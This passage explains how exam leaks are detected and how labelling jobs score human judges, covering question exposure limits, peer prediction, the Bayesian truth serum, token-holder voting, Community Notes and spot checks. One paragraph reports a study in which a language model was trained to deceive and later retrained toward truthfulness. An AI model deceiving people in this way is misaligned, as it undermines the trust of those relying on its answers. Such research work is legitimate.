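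ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). But the judge said Kaplan had proved that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible, a fault that ETS had since corrected. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns on standardised testing, cites a deposition in which ETS president Nancy Cole acknowledged that in November 1994 one or two people with good memories could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

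ETS had expected the design of the exam to prevent this. The computerised GRE was *adaptive*, meaning that the computer chose each question based on the answers so far, giving harder ones to people who were doing well. Different people should therefore have seen different questions. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, a technical account of the US military's computerised aptitude test, explains why they may not. Everyone starts with the same estimated ability, so a computer that always picks the most informative question gives everyone the same first question. The second is one of only two, depending on whether the first answer was right. A few highly informative questions therefore appear in a large share of the tests.

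The GRE had further trouble in 2002, when test-takers in China, Taiwan and South Korea used leaked material from websites so widely that the authorities stopped the adaptive exam and went back to paper, according to Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues (2026) in *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing*.

### The Sympson-Hetter method

The first remedy for the military test was to pick the opening question at random from the five most informative, the next from the best four, and so on until the fifth, which the computer chose as before. This made the sequence harder to predict, but the best questions still came up too often. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* notes that exams still widely use variations of this method, although it may not hold any one question to a target rate of use.

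Sympson and Hetter designed a method in 1985 that does set such a limit. It places a filter between choosing a question and showing it:

1. The exam organisation sets the largest share of test-takers who may see any one question, such as one in three.
2. Every question starts with a 100% chance of passing the filter.
3. A computer simulates the exam for a large group of imaginary test-takers. Whenever it chooses a question, it draws a random number to decide whether the question passes. If not, it sets that question aside for that person and tries the next best.
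4. For each question, the computer counts the share of test-takers for whom it chose the question, whether or not the question passed.
5. If that share is above the limit, the question's new chance of passing is the limit divided by the share. Otherwise it is 100%.
6. The computer checks that enough questions always pass to give everyone a full-length test, and raises some chances to 100% if necessary.
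7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until the exposure of the most-used question settles close to the limit. The real exam then uses the final chances.

A small example shows why the method needs several rounds. Suppose each test-taker answers one question, everyone has the same ability, and the computer prefers question A to B and B to C. Each question may be shown to at most one in three test-takers.

| Round | Chance of passing: A, B, C | Share who see A | Share who see B | Share who see C |
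|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 100%, 100% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 33%, 50%, 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

After the first round, the computer cuts A's chance to a third. The two-thirds of people who no longer see A all see B instead, which puts B over the limit. Because the computer chose B for 67% of people, it cuts B's chance to 33 ÷ 67, or one half. In the third round, no item exceeds the limit.

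In the simulations for the military's paragraph comprehension test, the most-used question went to everyone in the first round, 54% of people in the second and 41% in the third, and the share then levelled off at about 35%. Scores became slightly less precise because people no longer always received the most informative question. The loss of precision was very small on the arithmetic test and more noticeable for people of average ability on the paragraph comprehension test.

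Limiting the popular questions does not guarantee that the others get used. A fourth question, ranked below C, would never appear in the tiny exam. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) mentions this weakness, and *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) points out that the organisation has then wasted effort writing the neglected questions. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* describes a proposed design for the international school assessment PISA that chooses questions partly at random. The randomness is strongest at the start of the test, when the estimate of a student's ability is still rough.

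A labelling job that draws gold questions at random shows them all about equally often, so such a method has little to correct. It becomes useful when the organiser wants particular kinds of question in every quiz. If only five of the 100 gold questions contain an invented quotation, and every quiz must include one of them, each of the five appears in 20% of quizzes, twice the share of a typical gold question.

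### Rotating pools and retiring questions

The Sympson-Hetter limit applies only to the share of people who see a question. If 100,000 people take an exam in a year, about 33,000 of them will see a question at the one-in-three limit. Exam organisations therefore also change the questions over time. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, notes that many adaptive exams rotate several pools of questions. The pools have to be equally difficult, or a candidate's result will depend on the date of the exam.

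*Examination Development*, a policy of NREMT, the US body that certifies emergency medical technicians, lets staff reuse permanently retired questions as practice material. Once published, these questions can never return to an exam. A committee also sets a schedule for how much exposure to allow.

The limit can be too low as well as too high. The testing company PSI gives the example of an organisation that accepts 750 views of each question a year and sets its number of exam versions to match. For an exam with 50 candidates a year, PSI advises against a second version, because 25 answers per question would be too few to check whether the question works.

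In the same way, an organiser can work out how many gold questions a job needs by dividing the expected number of gold answers by the number of views allowed per question. With nine pages per judge, the example job produces about 1,410 gold answers, so it needs about 141 questions if each is retired after ten views, or about 282 if each is retired after five. Ten views provide enough answers to notice most errors in the key. A stricter limit makes sense if judges know one another or the job will run for months. If the organiser reuses questions in a later job, their view counts should carry over, since many of the same people may return. The organiser can add retired questions to the visible set that teaches judges the standard.

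A larger set also reduces what one judge can learn from another. Two judges who each answer *n* gold questions drawn at random from a set of *G* have *n*² ÷ *G* in common on average. Judges who complete nine pages answer 19 gold questions, so two of them have an average of 3.6 in common with a set of 100 and 0.8 with a set of 470.

Some exams now have far larger sets of items. Duolingo (2024) reports that its online English test, which universities use for admissions, has so many items that any two tests share very few. On its blog, Duolingo says the pool has tens of thousands. New items usually need a trial period to establish their difficulty, which slows replacement. According to Duolingo's *What if new test items didn't need to wait*, its researchers have built a system that introduces and scores new items immediately. These are the company's own descriptions, and they do not show how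 much cheating the large pool prevents.

In India, exam leaks have led to similar plans. Free Press Journal's *NEET Paper Leak Row* (2026) reports that a parliamentary panel recommended large, regularly updated question banks. Jagran Josh's *NTA Paper Leak Prevention* (2026) reported in November that the National Testing Agency, which runs major entrance exams, had enlisted more than 5,000 experts and translators to build one. The agency had also decided to rerun some papers of UGC-NET, a national exam, and the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi had accused it of setting faulty papers and repeating old questions, according to The New Indian Express' *'Modi ji, look at what your NTA has done'* (2026).

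A large question bank makes each stolen question less valuable, but building it means that thousands more people see some of the questions. The risk is smaller if each writer sees only a small part of the bank and only a small team knows which questions will appear.

### Signs that a question has leaked

When a question leaks, more people answer it correctly. An adaptive exam gives each question mainly to people of a suitable ability, so the share of wrong answers should stay roughly level from day to day. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, fit a curve to this daily share and flag a question if the share falls by more than chance would explain. The curve also estimates when the leak began, so the exam organisation can rescore later test-takers without that question.

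In a simulated exam where thieves memorised questions during the first four days, the method caught about 94% of the slowest leaks and about 99% of the others. It also wrongly flagged between 4% and 8% of the questions that had not leaked, mostly easy ones that nearly everyone answers correctly. The method took three to five days to detect the faster leaks, and by then at least three-quarters of test-takers knew the question. It took more than 17 days to detect the slowest leaks, by which time 58% knew the question.

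Liu, Han and Li also applied the method to a real exam that changed its pool every ten days, and it flagged 32 of 2,905 questions. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone could have produced about 145 flags, so the 32 flags are not evidence that any questions had leaked. They still advise removing flagged questions at least temporarily, since losing a few does little harm.

The share of right answers can rise without cheating. Gorham (2005), in *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years*, expects heavily exposed exam questions to look easier over time, but notes that changes in teaching can make other questions look harder. In a labelling job, judges may improve with practice.

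Speed is further evidence of a leak, because people who already know an answer tend to give it unusually fast. The test in van der Linden and Belov's *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* counts the right answers that came suspiciously quickly. For harder questions that separate strong and weak candidates well, it detected leaks almost perfectly with no more than ten people who knew the question in advance. *Detecting Compromised Items With Response Times* (2025) found that adding response times made detection faster and more accurate.

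Leaks appear to be rare in some real exams. Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016), in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, examined two professional licensing exams. In the one that gave everybody the same questions, they found signs of exposure in two of 111 questions and signs of advance knowledge in two of 1,172 candidates. They found neither in the adaptive exam.

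Most labelling jobs collect too few answers to each gold question to show whether it has leaked. In the simulated exam, about 50 people a day saw each question, while in the example job only 14 people see each gold question in total. If judges normally get a question right 90% of the time, there is a 23% chance that all 14 will get it right even if it hasn't leaked.

The organiser can instead compare judges' scores on old gold questions as a group with their scores on new ones. Johnson, Rankin and colleagues (2019) describe a similar check for exams, which compares a candidate's results on questions believed to be exposed with their results on unexposed ones. For the example job, the organiser could write 130 gold questions, hold back 30 chosen at random, and mix them in with the others halfway through. Random choice keeps the two groups about equally difficult, and using both at the same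 time keeps practice from favouring either group. If judges score 95% on the old questions and 85% on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. About 140 answers of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, and the second half of the job yields about 330 gold answers, which is enough for the check.

A gap between scores on old and new questions is a reason to replace the old ones before accusing anyone. Similarly, Bungaro and colleagues propose that when a test-taker's answer times look suspicious during an exam, the computer should switch that person to more secure questions without imposing a penalty, because the suspicion may be wrong. In simulations, this made ability estimates much more accurate for people who had cheated and did not affect the estimates for anyone else. In a labelling job, the organiser could keep a small reserve of unused gold questions for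 judges whose scores look too good, and base their pay on those answers.

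## Scoring judges against one another

Gold questions take expert time to write and become less useful as judges see them, and some items have no answer that experts agree on. *Peer scoring* pays judges according to how their answers relate to other judges' answers, so it needs no answer key. It requires several judges to answer the same items, which is already standard in most jobs. The danger is that the judges jointly control the standard used to set their pay.

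### Paying for a match

The simplest kind of peer scoring is *output agreement*, which pays two judges whenever their answers match. It became well known through the ESP game, designed to get people to label pictures on the web for fun. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes how it worked. The game paired strangers at random and showed both the same image, but neither could see what the other typed. Once both had typed the same word, they earned points and moved on to the next image. Each pair had two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 images. In four months, 13,630 people produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 images.

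Players who could talk to each other could have agreed on a word without looking at the picture. The server therefore started games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who logged in together would probably get different partners, and it did not pair players with the same internet address. A large group could still have used a website to agree to type "a" for every image. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, then match players with recordings of earlier honest games until the trick stopped working.

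Once a pair agreed on a word for an image, that word became a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for the same image. This led players to move from general labels such as "man" and "picture" to more specific ones.

The taboo words did not fully solve the problem. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic describe a program they wrote that played without seeing the images. It guessed each label from the labels the image already had, and agreed with its human partner on 69% of images. On images with at least one taboo word it agreed on 81%, presumably because the taboo words helped it guess. Labels that a program can predict this way add little information, so they proposed giving more points for less predictable words.

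Matching also discourages judges from using special knowledge. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen's *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* shows that output agreement draws out what people all know and know that they share, rather than what each person believes.

In a labelling job, this can suppress the answers the organiser wants. Suppose 10% of chatbot answers contain a factual error, and judges are right 80% of the time whether or not there is one. Because errors are rare, when a judge thinks they have found one, the chance that it is real is only 31%, and the chance that another judge will also say "yes" is 38%. Saying "no" matches the other judge 62% of the time. If the organiser pays for matches, a judge who understands this will never report an error.

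### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* to remove this pressure to join the majority. Their method uses each judge's answer to predict what another judge will say, then pays for the accuracy of the prediction. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, set it out for yes-or-no answers:

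1. The organiser works out how likely a second judge is to say "yes" if the first judge saw an error, and how likely if the first judge saw none.
2. The first judge answers "yes" or "no".
3. The organiser turns that answer into the matching prediction about a second judge, chosen at random.
4. A proper scoring rule pays the first judge according to how well the prediction fits what the second judge said.

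In the example, a "yes" becomes a prediction of 38%, and a "no" becomes a prediction of 22%. The quadratic rule then gives these payments:

| First judge's answer | Second judge says "yes" | Second judge says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "No" | 0.39 | 0.95 |

If the second judge is honest, a judge who has seen an error expects 0.76 from saying "yes" and 0.74 from saying "no". A judge who has seen none expects 0.80 from "yes" and 0.83 from "no". In both cases the judge expects more from answering honestly, even though a judge who reports an error expects the second judge to disagree.

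This makes honesty an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answers while everyone else stays honest. But there are other equilibria, including one in which all judges say "no" without reading anything. Each judge then earns 0.95 an item, compared with an average of 0.81 when all are honest. A judge who switched to "yes" while the others kept saying "no" would earn only 0.85.

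Kong and colleagues prove that, when there are two possible answers, an organiser can usually make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium by choosing a suitable scoring rule and slightly changing the payments. But the organiser has to know in advance how common errors are and how accurate the judges are, and seldom knows either when starting a new job.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the judges. Each judge answers two questions: "Does this answer contain an error?" and "What share of the other judges will say that it does?" The score for the first answer is

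ln(share of judges who gave that answer ÷ share that judges predicted would give it),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everybody's predictions. An answer therefore scores well when it is more common than people expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

This works because seeing an error makes a judge expect more "yes" answers than other people do. In the example, judges who see an error predict that 38% will say "yes", and the rest predict 22%. If the error is real, 80% of a large crowd will say "yes", but the average prediction is 34%. Each "yes" scores ln(0.80 ÷ 0.34), or about 0.85, and each "no" scores −1.17. If there is no error, a "yes" scores −0.19 and a "no" scores 0.07. A judge who has seen an error thinks there is a 31% chance that it is real, so they expect to score 0.13 by saying "yes" and −0.31 by saying "no".

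The original version needs a large crowd for every item, far more than the three judges in the example job. It also assumes that judges start with the same expectations and differ only in what they saw. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) cites published data in which people started with very different expectations. Later versions work with as few as two or three judges. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) reports that in one of these versions, judges who all give the same fixed answer receive the highest possible reward.

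### Subtracting agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a rule that removes the reward for blind agreement and asks for only one answer per item. It uses the fact that each judge answers many items. Two judges who say "yes" to everything agree on the same item, but they agree just as often when the organiser compares one judge's answer to one item with the other's answer to a different item. Two judges who read the items agree more often on the same item. In its simplest form, the rule has four steps:

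1. Two judges, who don't know each other's identity, answer sets of items that partly overlap.
2. The organiser takes an item that both answered and gives each judge one point if their answers match.
3. The organiser then takes one of the first judge's other items and a different one of the second judge's, and deducts a point from each judge if those two answers match.
4. The organiser repeats this for every shared item and adds up the points.

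Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, make their mistakes independently, and face items where "yes" and "no" are right equally often. On the same item, they match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. On different items, they match 50% of the time. Their expected score is the difference, 0.18 per item. If both always say "yes", they match 100% of the time in each comparison and score 0. If only one always says "yes", they match whenever the other says "yes", which is half the time in either comparison, so the expected score is again 0.

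For judges with accuracies *p* and *q*, and a share *s* of items where "yes" is right, the expected score is

2 × (2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1) × *s* × (1 − *s*).

A judge who guesses has *p* = ½, which makes the expression zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone makes a full effort and answers honestly. Judges who all reverse their answers earn the same amount, but they still have to read the items, so they gain nothing by reversing.

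The formula also gives the cost of the rule. Reading an item in the example job takes 27 seconds longer than guessing, and that extra time is worth 9 cents at $12 an hour. The table shows how much a point must be worth to cover those 9 cents for judges who are 80% accurate.

| Share of items where "yes" is right | Expected score per item | Smallest payment per point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | $0.50 |
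| 20% | 0.12 | $0.78 |
| 10% | 0.065 | $1.39 |
| 5% | 0.034 | $2.63 |

When one answer is rare, even careful judges' answers match only slightly more often on the same item than on different items. The organiser therefore has to pay much more per point, and luck has a larger effect on pay.

The score can also be negative, which is a problem on platforms that allow bonuses but not fines. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each item's score. At 50 cents a point, that would pay every judge an extra 50 cents an item, including those who read nothing, to obtain 9 cents' worth of effort. It is cheaper to total the points over many items and pay nothing for a negative total. Over 100 balanced items, careful judges would average 18 points. Someone who always says "yes" would finish above zero about half the time by luck, and would be paid for about 3 points on average.

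The score is much noisier than gold questions for telling good judges from mediocre ones. Telling a judge with 90% accuracy from one with 80% would take about 200 gold answers. With the score, and partners at 80%, it would take about 2,000 shared items each, or about 900 if the organiser averages the deduction over many pairs of items. A judge's score also depends on their partners. A careful judge whose partner guesses has an expected score of zero, so the organiser should compare each judge with many others.

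The most serious weakness is the proof's assumption that judges learn nothing about an item without effort. Suppose half the chatbot answers are longer than 200 words, and two judges both say "yes" to the long ones and "no" to the short ones. They match on every shared item and on half the comparisons between different items, so they score 0.50, nearly three times as much as careful judges. Length is a *cheap signal*, something judges can observe with almost no effort. A chatbot's judgement works the same way if several judges paste it in. Topic is also a cheap signal, because if answers to medical questions usually contain errors and answers to cookery questions usually don't, judges can score well by looking only at the topic. The organiser can stop judges from gaining by using topic if the items for the deduction come from the same topic.

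Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted person has judged each item, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. This result rests on the same assumption about effort. To guard against judges using low-effort signals, the organiser needs to have trusted people check some answers directly.

### More than two possible answers

The rule can go wrong when judges choose from a scale. Suppose two teachers grade essays as poor, fair or good. They often disagree about whether a weak essay is poor or fair, but they rarely confuse either with good. The table shows how often each pair of grades occurs when both teachers grade the same essay.

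| | Second teacher: poor | Second teacher: fair | Second teacher: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher: poor | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| First teacher: fair | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| First teacher: good | 3% | 5% | 32% |

Honest teachers match on 60% of shared essays. Each gives 30% poor, 30% fair and 40% good, so they match on 34% of different essays, and their score is the difference, 0.26. If both write "fair" whenever they think an essay is poor, they match on 84% of shared essays and 52% of different ones. Their score rises to 0.32, so the organiser would be paying them to stop using "poor".

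The rule for two answers is safe only if one judge's choice of a grade makes every other grade less likely from a second judge. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) tested this condition on 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

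Their solution, *correlated agreement*, changes what counts as a match:

1. For each pair of grades, find how often two judges give that pair to the same item.
2. Subtract how often they would give it to two different items, which is the product of the two grades' overall frequencies.
3. If the result is positive, count the pair as a match.
4. Add a point for a match on a shared item and deduct one for a match on different items, as before.

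In the example, poor and fair occur together on 12% of shared essays but only 9% of different ones (0.30 × 0.30), so they count as a match. Honest teachers now score 0.32. Teachers who replace poor with fair also score 0.32, so they no longer gain by doing it. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under correlated agreement no strategy earns more than honest reporting, and every strategy that ignores the items earns less.

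The rule can still leave ties like the one between poor and fair, and about half of the 104 questions had grades it could not separate. An organiser who needs to distinguish tied grades has to rely on teachers having no reason to report one in place of the other, or check the grades with gold questions.

The organiser also has to know which pairs of grades are correlated. They can estimate this from half the items to score the other half, then swap the halves, so that judges' answers don't affect the rule used to score them. The number of items needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible grades, so a small job with a ten-point scale would not have enough.

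### How people played a peer prediction game

These proofs show what judges could gain from each strategy, but judges may not choose the honest one. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers played children who each secretly received one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears, from the same house. The house gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, depending on its type, so a child's own sweet was a clue to what the others got. Each player then reported either M&M's or gummy bears to a clown, who paid them according to what everyone reported.

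Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. In the first version, two players who both claimed M&M's could earn $1.50 each for the round, while honest play earned an average of 91 cents. The three later versions were designed to make coordination harder or less profitable.

| Version | Pay per round if all make the same claim | Average pay per round if all are honest | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended with all honest |
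|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One claim pays best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2. Both claims pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3. Matching everyone is never stable | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5% | none |
| 4. Matching everyone pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

In the second version, players coordinated without communicating by using the fact that gummy bears were slightly more common. Gao and colleagues had hoped that players would not know which sweet to choose. The third and fourth versions stopped most coordination but did not make players honest. More than half the players in the third answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

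The payment rule in the first four versions gave people a reason to think about lying. When a fifth group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with about 15% to 20% of players in the first, third and fourth versions. In the second, 32% of players started out honest.

The experiment favoured flat pay in some ways. Players already knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no effort, whereas a judge on a flat wage has a reason to skip the reading. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet, and Kong and colleagues point out that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium. Players also kept the same partners for the whole game, which a labelling platform can avoid. The payments came from the older kind of peer prediction, which scores one item at a time, so the results do not show how people would respond to correlated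 agreement. However, the third and fourth versions suggest that making blind agreement unprofitable is not enough to make people honest.

### Experiments with other results

Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues in which blind coordination did not appear to be a problem. Participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without talking. Lehmann reviews two further trials in which a related rule improved the data slightly but significantly. In one, students graded classmates, and in the other, online workers reported on themselves. The researchers in both trials explained only the basic features of the rule.

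Baillon, Peker and van der Zee found evidence that peer scoring makes people work harder, in an experiment that Lehmann also reviews. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. People betting on the right answer did the most extra work, followed by people betting on one another's answers, and then people on a flat fee. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. In a separate study, a very similar scheme made no difference to how truthfully people answered.

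Most tests of the truth serum provide little evidence about the scoring formula, because researchers didn't explain it to participants and instead told them that a scientific method would pay them more for honest answers. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that honesty would pay. Shaw, Horton and Chen also used a description of the truth serum in the incentive they found effective on Mechanical Turk.

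An organiser should be careful about telling judges that honesty gives them the best expected score. This is true for forecasters when a proper scoring rule pays them against the real outcome. Under peer scoring, it is true only if the other judges are honest and several other assumptions hold. If they don't, judges on a long job may find out and stop believing other instructions.

Lehmann's review covers more than 25 schemes and concludes that it is too early to recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence is sparse and weak, which Lehmann blames mainly on the schemes' complexity. People cannot respond to an incentive they do not understand, and researchers struggle to test a rule they cannot explain to participants. Later schemes tend to have better theoretical guarantees but to be harder to explain. No scheme fully prevents judges from colluding.

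The complexity of a scoring rule may matter less when the participants are AI models, because training adjusts a model to its reward without anyone explaining the rule. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rewarded a language model's answers according to how much they helped a second, far smaller model predict other models' answers. Training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness the larger model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

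### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, in which the organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so trying to predict it is much like trying to predict the truth. Colluding is also harder for a whole group than for two people. The method suits questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades, or ever.

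Lehmann describes a test in which 1,284 people recruited through Prolific worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group received a flat fee, a second earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. The third group was clearly more accurate than the first. It was slightly less accurate than the second, though the difference could have been due to chance. The third group also spent as long on the questions as the second and consulted as many sources.

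This is the most encouraging result for peer scoring, but the experiment did not test the full proposed scheme. Participants had to predict a team of experts rather than people like themselves. The experts' own pay depended on the real outcomes, so participants probably assumed that they would be close to right. If two groups of ordinary workers had to predict each other, they would have less reason to expect the other group to do careful research.

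In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams reached fairly similar answers. Nobody can check those answers against the truth, so the study shows how to run the method but not how accurate it is.

A forecaster with private knowledge still has a reason to hold it back, because the other group's median will probably not reflect it. An organiser using reciprocal scoring could ask forecasters to write down their evidence separately and pay for useful evidence that others missed.

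### Votes by token holders

Some online services use output agreement with larger sums at stake, letting people vote on disputed facts and rewarding those who vote with the majority. Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on a blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its digital tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. UMA, which settles disputed questions for the prediction market Polymarket, lets all its token holders vote and weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter has deposited. Voters on the losing side lose a small part of their deposit.

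UMA keeps votes secret until voting closes, and Kleros can do the same, so voters cannot copy the running total. They can still discuss a dispute in public beforehand. Since a vote pays only if it agrees with the majority, a voter who expects the majority to be wrong earns more by voting with it.

Large holders make this worse. Someone with 25% of the votes in a token-weighted election needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. If others know how that person will vote, they have a financial reason to follow. Drawing jurors at random reduces a large holder's power in small disputes. Someone who owns 25% of the deposited tokens has about a 16% chance of controlling a majority on a Kleros jury of three. On appeal, the jury grows to seven and then fifteen, which cuts the chance to 7% and then below 2%. Larger juries don't help against someone who owns more than half the tokens.

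An attacker may not need many tokens. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a bribe that can cost nothing. Suppose voters earn $10 for being in the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. Voting for the false answer now pays $10 if it wins and $11 if it loses, while voting for the true answer pays $10 if it wins and nothing if it loses. If every voter chooses the better-paid option, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still has to convince voters that the promise is good, which requires having enough money to pay them if the plan fails.

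UMA has had several disputed votes. In March 2025, its voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, a question on which people had bet about $7 million on Polymarket. They voted yes, although the two countries had not yet signed a deal. Press reports said that one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the question but gave no refunds.

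A few months later, UMA voters settled a question worth more than $200 million about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. They decided that he had not, although several news outlets had called his outfit a suit. The wording of the question was as much to blame as the voting. When a standard is vague, voters have little basis for their answers except what they expect other voters to say. The organiser of such a vote should write precise criteria first and avoid letting people vote on questions they have bet on.

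### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, handles agreement differently. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it as helpful. The method that X has published fits every rating to a formula:

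rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A program estimates all these quantities from the ratings, so nobody has to declare a political position. If a note gets good ratings from only one side, the last term accounts for them and the note's helpfulness stays low.

In a simplified example, 80 of 100 raters lean one way and 20 lean the other. All 80 raters in the larger camp approve of the first note, and none of the other 20 do. The second note has the approval of 75% of each camp. A plain vote would favour the first note, by 80% to 75%. With viewpoints of +1 and −1, the formula gives each note a helpfulness equal to the average of the two camps' approval rates, which is 50% for the first note and 75% for the second. Adding more raters to the larger camp does not change these scores.

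Raters are unpaid, but they have a score. It rises when their rating matches the status a note eventually receives and falls when it conflicts, and they need a minimum score before they can write notes. To discourage copying, X counts only ratings made before the note's status became known. It also excludes raters from the final calculation if their early ratings too often disagreed with the result.

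A rater's score therefore still depends on agreeing with an outcome that other raters decide, so someone who correctly objects to a popular note loses points. Most notes never reach a final status, and ratings of those notes earn no points. A rater can gain points quickly by rating only notes whose outcome looks obvious, much as a paid judge might choose easy items.

The formula gives each account one rating per note and limits what a large one-sided group can achieve, so it protects against large voters better than token-weighted voting does. It is weaker against patient people who run many accounts. They could have some accounts rate like one camp and the rest like the other, then use them all to support the same false note. The formula would treat this as agreement between opponents.

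## Having trusted people re-judge a sample

Judges who all follow the same shortcut can game any score that depends only on their own answers. In a *spot check*, a trusted person from outside the group judges a randomly chosen item again, and the organiser compares the two answers.

### How to run a spot check

An organiser has to write gold questions before the job starts, but can choose items for spot checks after the judges have submitted their answers. These are ordinary items, so judges have nothing to recognise and no answer key to leak. But each expert answer tests only the judges who got that item, which is three people in the example job.

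The checker should be someone whose judgement the organiser has good reason to trust, such as a teaching assistant in a course with peer grading, or a judge with a long record of answering hidden gold questions correctly. The organiser should choose and pay the checker, because a labelling company that checks its own staff has a reason to find few mistakes.

A computer should draw the sample at random from everything the judges have submitted, because a manager who picks out odd-looking answers will miss bad answers that look normal.

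The checker must not see the first answer, or they could approve it without reading the item properly. Suppose a checker does this for half the items and reads the other half properly. A judge who is right 90% of the time is then approved 95% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time is approved 80% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15, so the organiser would have to double the bonus to give judges the same incentive to be careful.

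When the judge and the checker give different answers, the checker is sometimes the one who is wrong. If a judge is right on 90% of two-option items and a checker on 95%, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 14% of items. The judge is right in about a third of those cases. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement, seeing both answers but not who gave them. The organiser can then correct the item, pay or dock the judge, and record whether the checker was wrong.

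### Fixed pay plus spot checks

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares two ways of using a small number of spot checks. Both pay judges for agreeing with the trusted person on the checked items. One pays a fixed amount for every unchecked item, while the other uses peer scoring on those items. Gao and colleagues prove that the second needs at least as many checks as the first, even though it draws on more information.

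To see why, suppose judges earn $1 for each checked answer that is right, and reading an item takes 9 cents' worth of effort. Careful judges are right 80% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are right equally often, so judges who skip the reading and say "yes" to every long chatbot answer are right half the time.

1. With fixed pay for unchecked items, reading raises the expected payment for a checked item from 50 cents to 80 cents. By the effort condition, it is worth reading if the check rate is at least 9 ÷ 30, or 30%.
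2. Now suppose unchecked items earn 50 cents a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts blind agreement. Judges who all read earn an average of 9 cents per unchecked item. Judges who all go by length earn 25 cents.
3. The organiser's checks now have to make up for that difference as well as the effort. Judges as a group earn more by reading only if the check rate is at least 54%.
4. If everyone already goes by length, one judge who starts reading no longer matches the others and loses the 25 cents. Reading pays for that judge only at a check rate of 62% or more.

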